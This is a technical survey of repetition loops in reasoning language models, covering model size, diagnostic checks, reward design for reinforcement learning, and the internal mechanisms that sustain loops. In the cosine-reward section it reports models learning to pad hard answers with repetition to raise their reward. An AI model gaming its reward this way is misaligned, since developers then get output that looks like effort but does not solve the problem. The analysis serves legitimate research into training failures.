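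An impasse can also come from the problem itself. One of the LoopBench examples asks for a path through a four-dimensional grid from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9). Each move changes one coordinate by 1, and apart from the start and the goal, every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 is blocked. The sum has to go from 0 to 36 in steps of 1, so it must pass through 3, where every point is blocked. A model that keeps searching is missing the step of concluding that no path exists.

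Missing facts can have a similar effect. The larger Gemma 4 models fell into semantic loops on difficult factual prompts, which Lazaridis and colleagues consider consistent with a gap in knowledge, though they did not establish the cause. Reasoning sometimes made loops more frequent. When asked to list the episodes of *The Wire*, the 31B model looped in 5 of 8 outputs with reasoning on and in none with it off.

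Numerical loops seem to start differently. Duan and colleagues attribute them to calculations with long runs of repeating digits, which fill the recent text until the model continues the pattern. Loop rates before and after later training support this distinction. At a temperature of 0.6, the base version of Qwen3-8B, which has had no training in reasoning or following instructions, had numerical loops in 20.6% of LoopBench outputs and statement loops in 1.7%. The rates for the reasoning version were 18.9% and 10.4%. The later training came with about six times as many statement loops but left numerical loops almost unchanged, so learning errors in chains of thought are a better explanation for statement loops than for numerical loops.

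### Do larger models loop less?

The AIME survey and LoopBench appear to conflict on how model size affects looping, which is relevant to the cause of loops. If Pipis and colleagues are right about learning errors, larger models should loop less, because they usually learn their training data more accurately. Duan and colleagues concluded that loops come from how models generate text, not from limited capacity.

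Temperature does not explain the disagreement. The table shows LoopBench results for two families at a low and a high temperature.

| Model | Statement loops at 0.1 | Statement loops at 1.0 | Numerical loops at 0.1 | Numerical loops at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.4% | 3.9% | 30.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.1% | 2.1% | 30.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45.4% | 2.2% | 21.4% | 11.4% |
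| Qwen3-8B | 10.3% | 2.1% | 25.3% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.1% | 1.3% | 29.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 0.9% | 33.4% | 18.0% |

In both families, the largest model had fewer statement loops than the smallest at both temperatures. Numerical loops fell with model size in the distilled family but rose in Qwen3. All these runs used a repetition penalty of 1.1, whereas the AIME survey used none. The penalty may have changed the loop rates, and neither study tested whether it affects how they vary with model size.

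Prompts and definitions explain more of the difference. The AIME survey mostly measured loops of words, while LoopBench's totals also include numerical loops, which become more common as Qwen3 models get larger. Part of that increase may come from LoopBench's definition, which can count correct digits as a loop. A larger model that follows instructions and writes out every digit could therefore score worse than a smaller one that gives up early. Neither paper tests this.

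In the survey, the loop rate of the distilled Qwen models fell by 27 percentage points between 1.5B and 7B, but only by 12 points between 7B and 32B. Duan and colleagues also tested no reasoning model smaller than 7B, so their data don't cover the range where the survey found the steepest fall.

They also compared models across families, where differences in training can hide the effect of size. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B looped on 15.4% of LoopBench at a temperature of 0.6. That is about half the rate of Qwen3-8B, which is the same size, and less than a third of the rate of DeepSeek's distilled 32B model. This is good evidence that size alone does not predict looping, though size may still have an effect when the training is the same.

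Pipis and colleagues tested that with the star-graph puzzles. They trained models with 1, 2 and 12 layers on the same task, with branches short enough for the largest model to learn. Under greedy decoding, the 1-layer model jumped from the root to the start an average of 52.96 times per walk, the 2-layer model 10.35 times and the 12-layer model not at all. Under Proposition 3.1, restarting should keep its original probability of 0.3, but averaged over all visits to the root, the 1-layer model gave it 0.745 and the 2-layer model 0.472. The team suggests that small networks learn the common, simple action first and overuse it, but has not tested this explanation.

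Model family also matters in base models. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, gave each model two random tokens, took its most probable next token, and repeated the process using only the latest two tokens each time. Four Pythia models, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, ended up repeating a single token from 37% to 80% of the starting pairs. Three GPT-Neo models, from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, did so from at most 5%. Both families were trained on the same collection of text, The Pile, so neither the text nor model size accounts for the gap. However, the test is very different from reasoning, and the effect disappeared in four of six models when the window was 16 tokens instead of two.

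The results suggest that a larger model will usually have fewer loops of words than a smaller one with the same training, but they give no reason to expect that scale will eliminate loops. Pipis and colleagues conjecture that a model of any size may loop when a problem is hard enough for it, and the Gemma 4 models' trouble with facts they can't recall fits that view.

### Checks for learning errors

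The simplest check is to compare a student model with its teacher. Both should answer the same prompts with the same token budget and temperature, and the same definition of a loop should apply to both. If the student loops far more, learning errors are the likely cause. If both loop at similar rates, the student may have learned the behaviour from the teacher's text, or the prompts may be too hard for both. When a model has no teacher, a larger model from the same family is a rough substitute.

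Another useful check is to compare the lengths of the student's and teacher's answers at a temperature high enough to stop most loops. In the star-graph tests, the model with a hard step still wrote overlong walks at a temperature of 1, while the model with only small errors did not. A student that stops looping but still writes much more than its teacher probably has not learned some steps, so a higher temperature will only hide the problem.

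A more specific check is to have the teacher continue the student's text from just before a loop, as in the contest example. The tester cuts the text after the last sentence that added something new, and both models write several greedy and sampled continuations. If the teacher moves on while the student loops again, progress was still possible from that point, and the student probably had not learned the next step.

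If a student's output is cut too late, the test mainly shows that repeated text makes further repetition likely, even for a model that would not have started the loop. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) cut students' outputs 200 tokens after repetition had started, and the teacher models continued the loop in 93% of cases under greedy decoding.

Cutting just before exact repetition can also be too late if a semantic loop came first. In the problem about numbers divisible by 22, the student got past its repeated contradiction but became stuck again while listing sets of three digits that add up to 17. Pipis and colleagues had the teacher continue from this second loop, and all five of its greedy continuations looped too, although all five from the earlier cut, at the first contradiction, had reached the correct answer. When a teacher also loops, the tester should try an earlier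 cut before concluding that the teacher lacks the step too.

The same effect can distort on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own solutions and the teacher model scores each token. Yu and colleagues found that once a student's text had started to repeat, the teacher assigned high probability to further repetition, so its scores did little to discourage it. During one training run, the share of outputs with loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. Developers should measure the loop rate throughout training, because close agreement between student and teacher can be a sign of looping.

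The last check compares easy problems with hard ones. The tester should first rank the problems by accuracy at a temperature where the model rarely loops, such as the 0.8 used in the AIME survey. Ranking by greedy accuracy would be circular, because looping on a problem would itself make the problem count as hard. After confirming that every problem in the hard group has a solution, the tester should measure loops under greedy decoding. More loops on hard problems suggest that the model has not learned some of the steps. More loops on easy ones, as with the Phi-4 reasoning models, suggest that the model has trouble stopping after it finds the answer, so training it on harder mathematics would probably not help.

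## Setting rewards so that reinforcement learning does not produce loops

In reinforcement learning, developers control how a model's attempts are scored but not the text itself, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Loops can therefore become more common if repetitive attempts score better than the alternatives. They can also persist through training if a looping attempt scores the same as any other failure.

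### Does reinforcement learning cause loops?

The evidence on whether reinforcement learning causes or reduces loops is mixed. The most direct comparison is between two Microsoft models in the AIME survey. Phi-4-reasoning was trained by imitation, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus is the same model after a light round of reinforcement learning. Under greedy decoding, Pipis and colleagues found loops in 43% of the first model's outputs and 45% of the second's. Repeated greedy outputs are nearly identical, so a two-point gap on 60 problems amounts to about one problem. In this pair, reinforcement learning had little or no effect on looping.

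One possible reason is that the model rarely looped during training. Developers often sample training attempts at a fairly high temperature, where the surveyed models rarely looped. If Microsoft did the same, there were few loops for the reward to affect, and the model's behaviour under greedy decoding could have stayed the same.

QwQ-32B looped least in the survey, although its developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning. It is also one of the two largest models surveyed, which may explain part of the difference.

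In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already learned to imitate QwQ-32B-Preview's long chains of thought. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Both models wrote longer and longer answers until many hit the length limit, and accuracy fell, at times almost to zero.

The same kind of reward had the opposite effect on the 1.5B distilled Qwen model. In *HAPO*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025) rewarded the model only for correct answers. Its average output on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 7,710 to 5,674 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 64.1% to 66.0%. They suspect this happened because their training questions were fairly easy. A reward for correctness alone can therefore lengthen or shorten answers, depending on the model and the problems.

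### Repetition when entropy rises

Training agents can also make entropy unstable. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens, so higher entropy means more random choices. In reinforcement learning on single questions, such as mathematics problems, entropy usually falls and stays low. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) found that it repeatedly rose sharply and fell again when they trained agents on simulated household tasks and online shopping.

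In 1,024 runs sampled at various points in training, the share of sentences that repeated within a response rose markedly during the surges. The shopping agents also more often chose product attributes that did not appear on the web page.

The proposed explanation starts with the similarity between successful and failed runs. The two kinds overlap heavily in the model's internal state, so an update that makes a failed run less probable can do the same to successful ones. For a group of attempts at one task, the average change in log-probability is proportional to

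A₁c₁ + A₂c₂ + … + A_G c_G.

Here G is the number of attempts, A is an attempt's advantage (how much better it scored than the rest of the group), and c measures how strongly a change to that attempt affects the whole group. Suppose a successful attempt has A = 1 and c = 2, and a failed attempt has A = −1 and c = 5. The sum of A × c is 2 − 5 = −3, so the update makes the group as a whole less probable.

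The lost probability spreads to other outputs, including repetitive ones that the model rarely produced before. The attempts then become more varied and interfere with each other less, so training can favour the successful ones again and entropy falls. Once the attempts become similar, the cycle restarts. Repetition that the model picked up during one entropy surge can persist into the next.

Repetition and entropy rose together in the measurements, but this does not prove that one causes the other. A repeated sentence is also a much looser criterion than a loop. The researchers added a training term that makes the model's internal states differ more between successful and failed runs. One Llama model's training collapsed without this term, and adding it raised the success rate from 0% to 79.69%. This supports their account of the instability, but it is only indirect evidence about repetition.

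### How a reward for length produces repetition

To control the growing length of answers, Yeo and colleagues replaced the simple reward with one that depends on length. They call it the cosine reward. For an answer of L tokens and a limit of L_max, it is

R(L) = r_end + ½ (r_start − r_end)(1 + cos(πL / L_max)),

where r_start is the reward for a very short answer and r_end the reward for one just under the limit. In their main setting, the reward for a correct answer falls from 2 to 1 as it gets longer, while the reward for a wrong answer rises from −10 to 0. An attempt that reaches the limit gets −10.

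| Share of the limit used | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| One quarter | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| One half | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| Three quarters | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under the limit | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| At the limit | −10.00 | −10.00 |

The design encourages short solutions to problems the model can solve and longer attempts at those it can't. It made answer length and training accuracy much more stable. With enough training, however, the model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. The word "alternatively" also became rarer, which suggests that the extra text contained fewer new approaches.

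The table shows why repetition can raise the reward. On a question the model cannot solve, a quick wrong answer gets −10, while a wrong answer just under the limit gets almost 0, whatever the extra text is. Padding can also raise the expected reward on questions the model might solve. If its answer is correct with probability q, answering at once gives an expected reward of 2q − 10(1 − q), or 12q − 10. Padding the answer to just under the limit gives about q. Answering at once is better only if q is above 10/11, or about 91%.

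This reward favours repetition that stops before the limit, since a loop that reaches it is penalised 10 points. But a model that has learned to pad its answers may not stop in time, because repeated text makes further repetition more likely.

Yeo and colleagues found that the pressure towards length, and the repetition it caused, increased when training accuracy was low. When they gave longer correct answers a higher reward, length grew explosively. Lowering the reward for correct answers relative to wrong ones also made answers longer, because an answer then had to be more likely to be correct before stopping was worthwhile.

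A safer design gives wrong answers no benefit from extra length. Huang and colleagues recorded the shortest correct answer the model had found for each question. A wrong answer got a negative reward if it was longer than that and 0 otherwise. This penalty and a bonus for short correct answers together cut the 1.5B model's average output length by 49%, while accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points. Length did not affect the reward on the hardest questions, which the model had never solved, so the method neither encourages nor discourages loops on them.

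Errors in checking answers can also encourage needless text. *MiroMind-M1* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open mathematics models, found that a widely used checking program mishandled answers with units, percentages or constants such as π. If the program marks a right answer as wrong, training discourages the model from stopping there. The team argues that the model may then learn to revise valid solutions and add unnecessary steps. Training gave better results after they repaired the checker.

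### What to do with attempts that run out of room

During training, a loop usually appears as an attempt that reaches the token limit without an answer. Developers can treat it as an ordinary wrong answer, punish it more severely, or leave it out of the update. The effect depends on the other attempts, because many training methods score each attempt relative to its group. A common one, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), calculates an attempt's advantage as

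A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation,

where R is its reward. A positive advantage makes the attempt's tokens more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable.

The table applies this to two made-up groups of four attempts. On the easier question, two attempts are correct, one is wrong, and one loops until it reaches the limit. On the harder question, three attempts finish with wrong answers and one loops. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0.

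| Treatment of the loop | Easier: correct | Easier: wrong | Easier: loop | Hard: wrong | Hard: loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of −1 | 0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Left out of the update | 0.71 | −1.41 | None | 0 | None |

A reward of 0 discourages the loop on the easier question but has no effect on the hard one, where all four attempts score the same. This gap is serious because most models loop more on hard problems.

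A reward of −1 discourages the loop on both questions. On the hard question, it also makes the three wrong answers more likely, so the model learns to guess when it would otherwise loop. Guessing saves computation but does not help the model solve the problem. The penalty is also the same for a loop and for a promising attempt that needed more tokens.

Leaving unfinished attempts out of training avoids penalizing promising long reasoning, but the model then learns nothing from the attempts that loop. A compromise is to leave out only the unfinished attempts with no detected loop and penalize the rest, which requires a reliable loop detector.

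A smaller penalty does not always have a weaker effect. On the hard question, a reward of −0.1 for the loop would give exactly the same advantages as −1 or −10, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, studied the effects of giving unfinished attempts a reward of 0. They wanted to shorten the reasoning of the 7B distilled Qwen model, so they set a limit of only 4,000 tokens, which many attempts exceeded without necessarily looping. Early in training, all 16 attempts at nearly half of the prompts scored 0. The advantages were also noisier, with an average variance of 0.40 at the 4,000-token limit, compared with 0.29 at 16,000. Entropy collapsed, which left the model with a narrow range of responses.

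Their solution kept the reward and changed the training method in three ways:

- They divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group. This also means that a smaller penalty has a smaller effect.
- They let a single update raise a token's probability further. The usual cap had mostly held back improbable tokens, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that begin a new line of reasoning.
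- They discarded prompts on which every attempt scored 0 or every attempt scored 1, and sampled others in their place.

With all three changes, the model's answers became more than 70% shorter without a lasting loss of accuracy. Poor results from a length limit can therefore come from the training method as well as the reward.

The third change can make loops harder to remove, because it discards the hard prompts on which every attempt fails. Li, Xiao and colleagues also dropped prompts with no correct attempt, so their repetition penalty could not act on them. Developers can avoid this by adding the penalty first and then discarding only groups in which all total rewards are equal.

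The limit can change during training. For the 32B MiroMind model, it rose from 16,384 tokens to 32,768 and then to 49,152. The short first stage reduces the computation that each loop can waste, and the later stages leave room for long solutions. But a larger limit can give worse results. With the same number of training samples, Yeo and colleagues got better results from a context window of about 8,000 tokens than from 4,000 or 16,000. They suggest that models need more training to use a longer window.

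### The repetition reward penalty

A repetition reward penalty lowers the reward for repeated text directly. In the version by Yeo and colleagues, token t receives

r_t = P if it belongs to a sequence of N tokens that has already appeared in the output, and r_t = 0 otherwise.

They set N to 40 and P to −0.05. A token receives the penalty only once, even if several repeated sequences contain it.

Suppose a model keeps writing the 10-token sentence "Wait, let me check the last sum again." Four copies contain 40 tokens and incur no penalty, because no 40-token sequence has repeated yet. With a fifth copy, tokens 11 to 50 match tokens 1 to 40, so the program penalises 40 tokens. The total penalty is 40 × −0.05 = −2, which cancels the largest possible reward for a correct answer. Each further copy adds another −0.5.

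Yeo and colleagues found that the penalty worked better when applied to the repeated tokens than when applied as a single deduction for the whole answer. A single deduction also discourages the useful reasoning before the loop, and it does not identify which tokens caused the penalty.

Placing the penalty on the right tokens is not quite enough, because reinforcement learning also credits each token with the rewards that come after it. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back this credit reaches. The total for token t is

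G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + ….

If a loop has 1,000 penalised tokens and the discount factor γ is 1, every token before the loop receives the full penalty of −50, including those in the first step of a sound argument. If γ is 0.99, the total at the start of the loop is about −5 and a token 500 places earlier receives only about −0.03, so the penalty falls mainly on the loop and the text just before it.

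The reward for a correct answer has to reach further back, because an early step may have made the solution possible. The team therefore gave the two rewards separate discount factors. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B under different combinations of these factors.

| Discount for correctness | Discount for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
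| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7% | 5.0% | 25.7% | 34.5% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5% | 2.1% | 19.5% | 30.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 25.5% |

With the correctness discount at 1, a repetition discount of 0.999 gave higher accuracy than 1 on three of the four benchmarks, while 0.99 did so only on MATH-500. These results give reasonable support for a local penalty, but not for making it as local as possible. They also do not show which setting produced the fewest loops.

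Discounting the correctness reward did much more harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, the model scored below its starting level on every benchmark. It quickly abandoned any approach that did not lead to an answer at once, so it often wrote "Alternatively" but made little progress.

### Results for and against the penalty

In the runs by Yeo and colleagues, adding the penalty to the cosine reward shortened the chains of thought and improved benchmark performance. The MiroMind models also benefited from a penalty, though a simpler one. It equals the share of the output's tokens that lie inside a detected loop:

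R′ = R − (tokens in the loop / all tokens).

The penalty is larger when a loop starts earlier. If a 16,000-token attempt starts to loop after 4,000 tokens and never stops, the penalty is 12,000/16,000 = 0.75. If the loop starts after 14,400 tokens, the penalty is 0.10. The penalty applies to the whole attempt, so useful reasoning before the loop also becomes less probable.

The team trained its 7B model with and without this penalty, and AIME scores were steadier with it. The team had left out the usual term that keeps a model close to its starting version, which gives the model more freedom to develop long reasoning but also makes it more likely to collapse into repetitive output. The comparison is encouraging, but it covers only one model and uses benchmark scores instead of loop rates.

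Huang and colleagues got worse results with a stricter penalty, equal to the share of tokens that belonged to any repeated sequence of three tokens. The table shows the results of adding this penalty to their length reward for the 1.5B model.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Tokens without penalty | Tokens with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.08% | 73.57% | 661 | 404 |
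| MATH500 | 81.05% | 73.05% | 2,978 | 2,782 |
| AIME 2024 | 26.56% | 17.71% | 8,171 | 6,996 |

Accuracy fell by about 5, 8 and 9 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the penalty was too strong, and suggest applying it to longer sequences and giving it a smaller weight. Three-token sequences are very short for mathematics, where a good solution may repeat "the number of" or "x = 2" many times.

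The penalty could also reverse the intended order of the rewards. Without it, every correct answer got at least 0.3 and every wrong answer got 0 or less. But a long correct answer with 40% of its tokens in repeated sequences could get 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 after the penalty. A short wrong answer without repetition would get 0, so training would favour the wrong answer.

These results support penalties that apply only to long exact repeats and are too small to make a correct answer score below a wrong one. Such penalties do not cover semantic loops, so a model might avoid the penalty by rephrasing the same idea. Rewarding or penalizing the wording of a chain of thought can also affect how useful it is for monitoring.

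### Rewarding parts of an answer separately

Some models find the right answer but keep reasoning until they abandon it. GRPO would give every token in such an attempt the same negative advantage, including those that led to the right answer. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces DASH, a method that splits an attempt wherever the model commits to an answer, for example by writing "the answer is 12".

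Suppose the correct answer is 12, and a model writes 12, then 15, then 12, then 20. DASH rewards the parts that end in 12 and penalises those that end in 15 or 20. If the model confirms 12 several times in a row, each confirmation earns less than the one before, down to a small minimum. The penalty grows towards the end of each part that leads to a wrong answer.

A 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA model averaged 56.95% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks when trained with GRPO and 58.13% with Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes a bias related to answer length. Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO raised the average to 59.45%, though accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. The model also abandoned its approach 41% less often, while its answers stayed almost the same length.

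In two examples from AIME 2025, the original model found the correct answer, moved away from it and ran out of tokens, while the trained model checked the answer once and stopped. DASH may therefore prevent some loops that start after an answer. But if a failed attempt loops before giving any answer, DASH gives its tokens no training signal, and if a model endlessly restates the right answer, each restatement still earns a little credit. Developers would need to add a penalty for repetition to the reward to handle both cases.

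### What to watch during a training run

A rising reward does not show that a model is improving. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide based on the author's own failed and successful runs, reports that one reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Four other measurements help to reveal loops: the loop rate, the share of attempts that reach the token limit, answer length and entropy. The table lists combinations of measurements that match the failures described above.

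| What changes | Likely cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Length and unfinished attempts rise, accuracy falls | Nothing in the reward restrains length | Whether the unfinished attempts contain loops |
| Wrong answers get longer, loop rate rises | Long wrong answers score better than short ones | The average reward for wrong answers at each length |
| Entropy surges, repeated sentences increase, reward stalls | Updates against failed runs also weaken successful ones | Whether successful runs are becoming less probable |
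| Entropy falls, length settles well below the limit | Easy prompts dominate training | The share of prompts on which all attempts score the same |
| Loop rate and accuracy both fall | The penalty also catches useful repetition | Penalised passages in correct answers |

Developers learn the most from answer length when they plot it separately for correct and wrong answers, because an average can hide padding on hard questions. Verma recommends checking the spread of rewards and answer length, along with entropy, if entropy collapses and then rises sharply.

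Developers should measure the loop rate on a fixed set of prompts that includes hard ones, rather than on the attempts sampled for training, which may contain few loops if the temperature is high. The test should also use a different detector from the one used in the reward. If the penalty covers only exact repeats of 40 tokens, a detector with the same rule would miss a model that has learned to repeat itself in slightly different words.

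## Why a loop keeps going once it has started

A language model that starts repeating itself rarely stops, because each repetition makes the next more probable. The model predicts each token from the text before it, and every repetition adds another example of the same words in the same order. Researchers call this self-reinforcement. Learning errors and badly designed rewards can explain why the repetition starts, but they don't explain why it continues.

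### Measuring self-reinforcement

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated a sentence such as "I love oranges" many times, gave the text to a model, and recorded the probability of "oranges" after each "I love". Later work has extended this measurement. The model generated none of the text, so they could control the number of copies exactly. Their model had 750 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia articles. They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeating each up to 100 times.

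A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens in all three sets. The probabilities kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. The effect does not depend on the sentence making sense, since random strings showed it too. The model probably did not learn it from frequent examples, because only about 0.02% of sentences in its training text repeated the sentence just before them.

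As a sentence was repeated, its probability rose faster and reached a higher level if it was more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, so a model's own output is especially easy to reinforce.

Chen and Wang repeated the measurement on eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 200 copies of English and Chinese sentences, dialogue, list items and code. They reported log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which show differences between probabilities close to 1 more clearly. The typical token's log-odds rose steeply over the first few repetitions, then kept rising slowly in most models. In three models, they fell by at most 0.6 after 60 to 110 repetitions. After 200 repetitions, they ranged from 6 in Llama-3.2-3B to 18 in Gemma-2-9B, or odds of about 400 to 1 and 66 million to 1 in favour of continuing.

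A model leaves a verbatim loop as soon as it picks a different token, so the probability of another full copy is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in that copy. The table shows this probability for a made-up 10-token sentence in which every token has the same log-odds, assuming a temperature of 1 and no restriction on which tokens the model can choose.

| Log-odds of each token | Probability of each token | Probability of another full copy | Average number of further copies |
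|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3% | 61.5% | 1.6 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 97.6% | 40 |
| 9 | 99.988% | 99.88% | 810 |
| 12 | 99.9994% | 99.994% | 16,000 |

If the log-odds of continuing the loop are 3 at each token, the loop ends after about 20 more tokens on average. At log-odds of 12, it would last about 160,000 tokens, five times the budget in the AIME survey.

In real sentences, some tokens have lower probabilities than others, and a model is most likely to leave the loop at the token with the lowest probability. In Chen and Wang's tests, the typical token passed a probability of 0.9 after one repetition. Depending on the model, it took between 5 and 71 repetitions before half of the sentences had every token above 0.9. Once a token is above 0.9, some common decoding settings rule out every alternative to it, so the model can't leave the loop there.

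Pipis and colleagues found a similar rise in two real looping traces from OpenThinker3-1.5B. In both, the probability of the most likely next token climbed towards 1 after the final loop began.

But a model may be more confident at the start of a real loop than at the start of a hand-made one. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, had small Pythia models continue 16,000 sentence openings under greedy decoding, and 82% of the continuations became repetitive. When they put two copies of each repeated passage into a new prompt without the original opening, the models continued the repetition there too. The models' confidence was low at first with the new prompts and rose within a few cycles, whereas in the original continuations it was high from the first cycle. The early period in which a loop is easy to leave may therefore be shorter than curves from hand-repeated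 text suggest, at least under greedy decoding.

### Inside the model during a loop

Duan and colleagues examined looping traces from two reasoning models, DeepSeek's 14B distilled Qwen model and Qwen3-8B. When a loop began, entropy fell abruptly towards zero, meaning the models assigned almost all the probability to one token at each step.

The team also examined the distilled model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. They compared the states at the same token, such as a "But" that opens a paragraph, from one cycle to the next. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction, rose to nearly 1, and the distance between the states fell to almost zero. A model in nearly the same state makes nearly the same prediction, so the twentieth cycle is no more likely to end the loop than the tenth.

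Attention followed a V-shaped pattern, with most of it on the very first tokens and the latest 128. Language models often attend heavily to the first tokens whatever they contain. As the loop continued, repeated text filled the latest tokens and drew a growing share of attention. Most of the useful reasoning from before the loop lay between the first and latest tokens, where attention was weaker.

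The team grouped sentences by internal state and found that ideas begin to repeat before words do. In the loops their early-warning method caught, the signal came on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before exact repetition. Reworded sentences may therefore reinforce each other too, but the measurements of repeated sentences cover only exact copies.

All these findings are correlations, because the team observed entropy, internal states and attention without changing them. Identical text would produce similar internal states whatever kept the loop going, so the similarity could be a cause of the repetition or a result of it.

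### Induction heads

A language model contains many attention heads, components that pick out earlier tokens and carry information from them to the current position. One kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current words and raises the probability of the token that followed them. If the text contains "the word is the pair sorted" and the model has just written "the word is the pair", the head attends to the earlier "sorted" and makes the model more likely to write it again.

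Models need to match and copy earlier text to reuse a name or variable correctly and to follow a pattern in a user's examples, which is called in-context learning. In a loop, each new copy adds another match that points to the same next token. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, summarises a theory that induction heads, the attention heads that do this copying, then dominate the prediction, suppress the contributions of other heads and make entropy collapse.

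The theory fits the fall in entropy that Duan and colleagues measured, but Mahaut and Franzon found that copying is only part of the process. They estimated how strongly each attention head in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model favoured the next token of the loop over its strongest rival. Two heads were active both in natural loops and when the prompt consisted of copied passages. In natural loops, they became fully active only at the second cycle, once the text contained two copies to match. Many other heads mildly favoured repetition in natural loops and none clearly opposed it, whereas with copied passages some heads increasingly favoured leaving the loop. Copying heads may therefore strengthen a natural loop that other parts of the model began, although this evidence is also observational and comes from small, older models.

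### Looping examples in one of every 1,000 training texts

Pipis and colleagues tested self-reinforcement by changing the training data. They used the star-graph puzzle with a hard choice at the root, where the training walks jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. In a new version, each training example had a 0.001 probability of being a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the root.

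Early in a walk, the new model restarted about as often as before. As it kept returning to the root, the probability of restarting rose towards 1 in most walks. Without the looping examples, this probability stayed roughly constant or drifted down. At a temperature of 0.2, the looping examples raised the average number of jumps from the root to the start from 6.16 to 33.52 per walk, and cut the success rate from 19.83% to 9.95%.

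So few examples can be enough because repetition is strong evidence about which type of walk is under way. In an ordinary walk, a round trip from the start to the root and back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. In a looping walk, it is certain. After k round trips, the odds that the walk is a looping one are

(0.001 / 0.999) × (1 / 0.21)ᵏ.

This gives a probability of 10% after three round trips, 71% after five and 98% after seven, so a perfect learner would become almost certain to continue too. The rising confidence is a correct prediction from the training data, but it doesn't help solve the puzzle.

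Making looping examples 0.1% of the data was not always enough. The puzzle where the model made only small, persistent errors needed 1%. With 1%, the probability of the model's favoured branch rose from 0.21 at the first visit to 0.80 at the tenth, but looping increased only slightly at a temperature of 0.2.

Pipis and colleagues suggest that language models may pick up the same tendency from a few heavily repetitive texts in their training data. If so, developers would have to filter out nearly all such texts to prevent it. Even that might not be enough, because models can also learn to copy from ordinary text, where copying is useful.

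### Switching off heads and neurons

Changing a trained model while it runs gives more direct evidence about which parts sustain a loop. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite 100 repetitive texts it had produced under greedy decoding, and switched off selected parts of the model at the point where repetition began.

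Switching off the 3% of heads that behaved most like induction heads sharply reduced repetition. However, switching off randomly chosen heads also reduced it somewhat, and switching off more induction heads brought some of it back. The team also switched off repetition neurons, which become more active once text starts to repeat. Doing this in the last fifth of the layers cut repetition by up to 40%.

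Both changes damaged in-context learning. In tests where the model had to recognise a pattern from ten examples, the share of matching cases it recognised fell by 53 to 77 percentage points without the induction heads and by 38 to 68 points without the late neurons. Switching off repetition neurons in the middle layers worked better, because it reduced repetition and lowered that share by only 2 to 7 points.

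*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) reports that activating internal features linked to repetition made models repeat themselves more. The effect was largest in GPT-2 small and weaker in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

These experiments show that the selected parts contribute to repetition, but not that every model relies on the same circuit. Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a repeated pattern and then activate repetition neurons. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found a partial match between the layers containing these heads and neurons in Gemma-2B, but no strong match in Pythia or LLaMA.

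### Can changing one neuron stop loops?

Lazaridis and colleagues ranked neurons in the Gemma 4 models by their estimated effect on the probability of the next loop token, permanently edited the leading candidates, and counted loops in complete outputs. In the smallest model, E2B, reversing the effect of one neuron removed all 13 loops in 128 outputs. Switching off the three highest-ranked neurons in the same layer left four loops, so other neurons could apparently take over.

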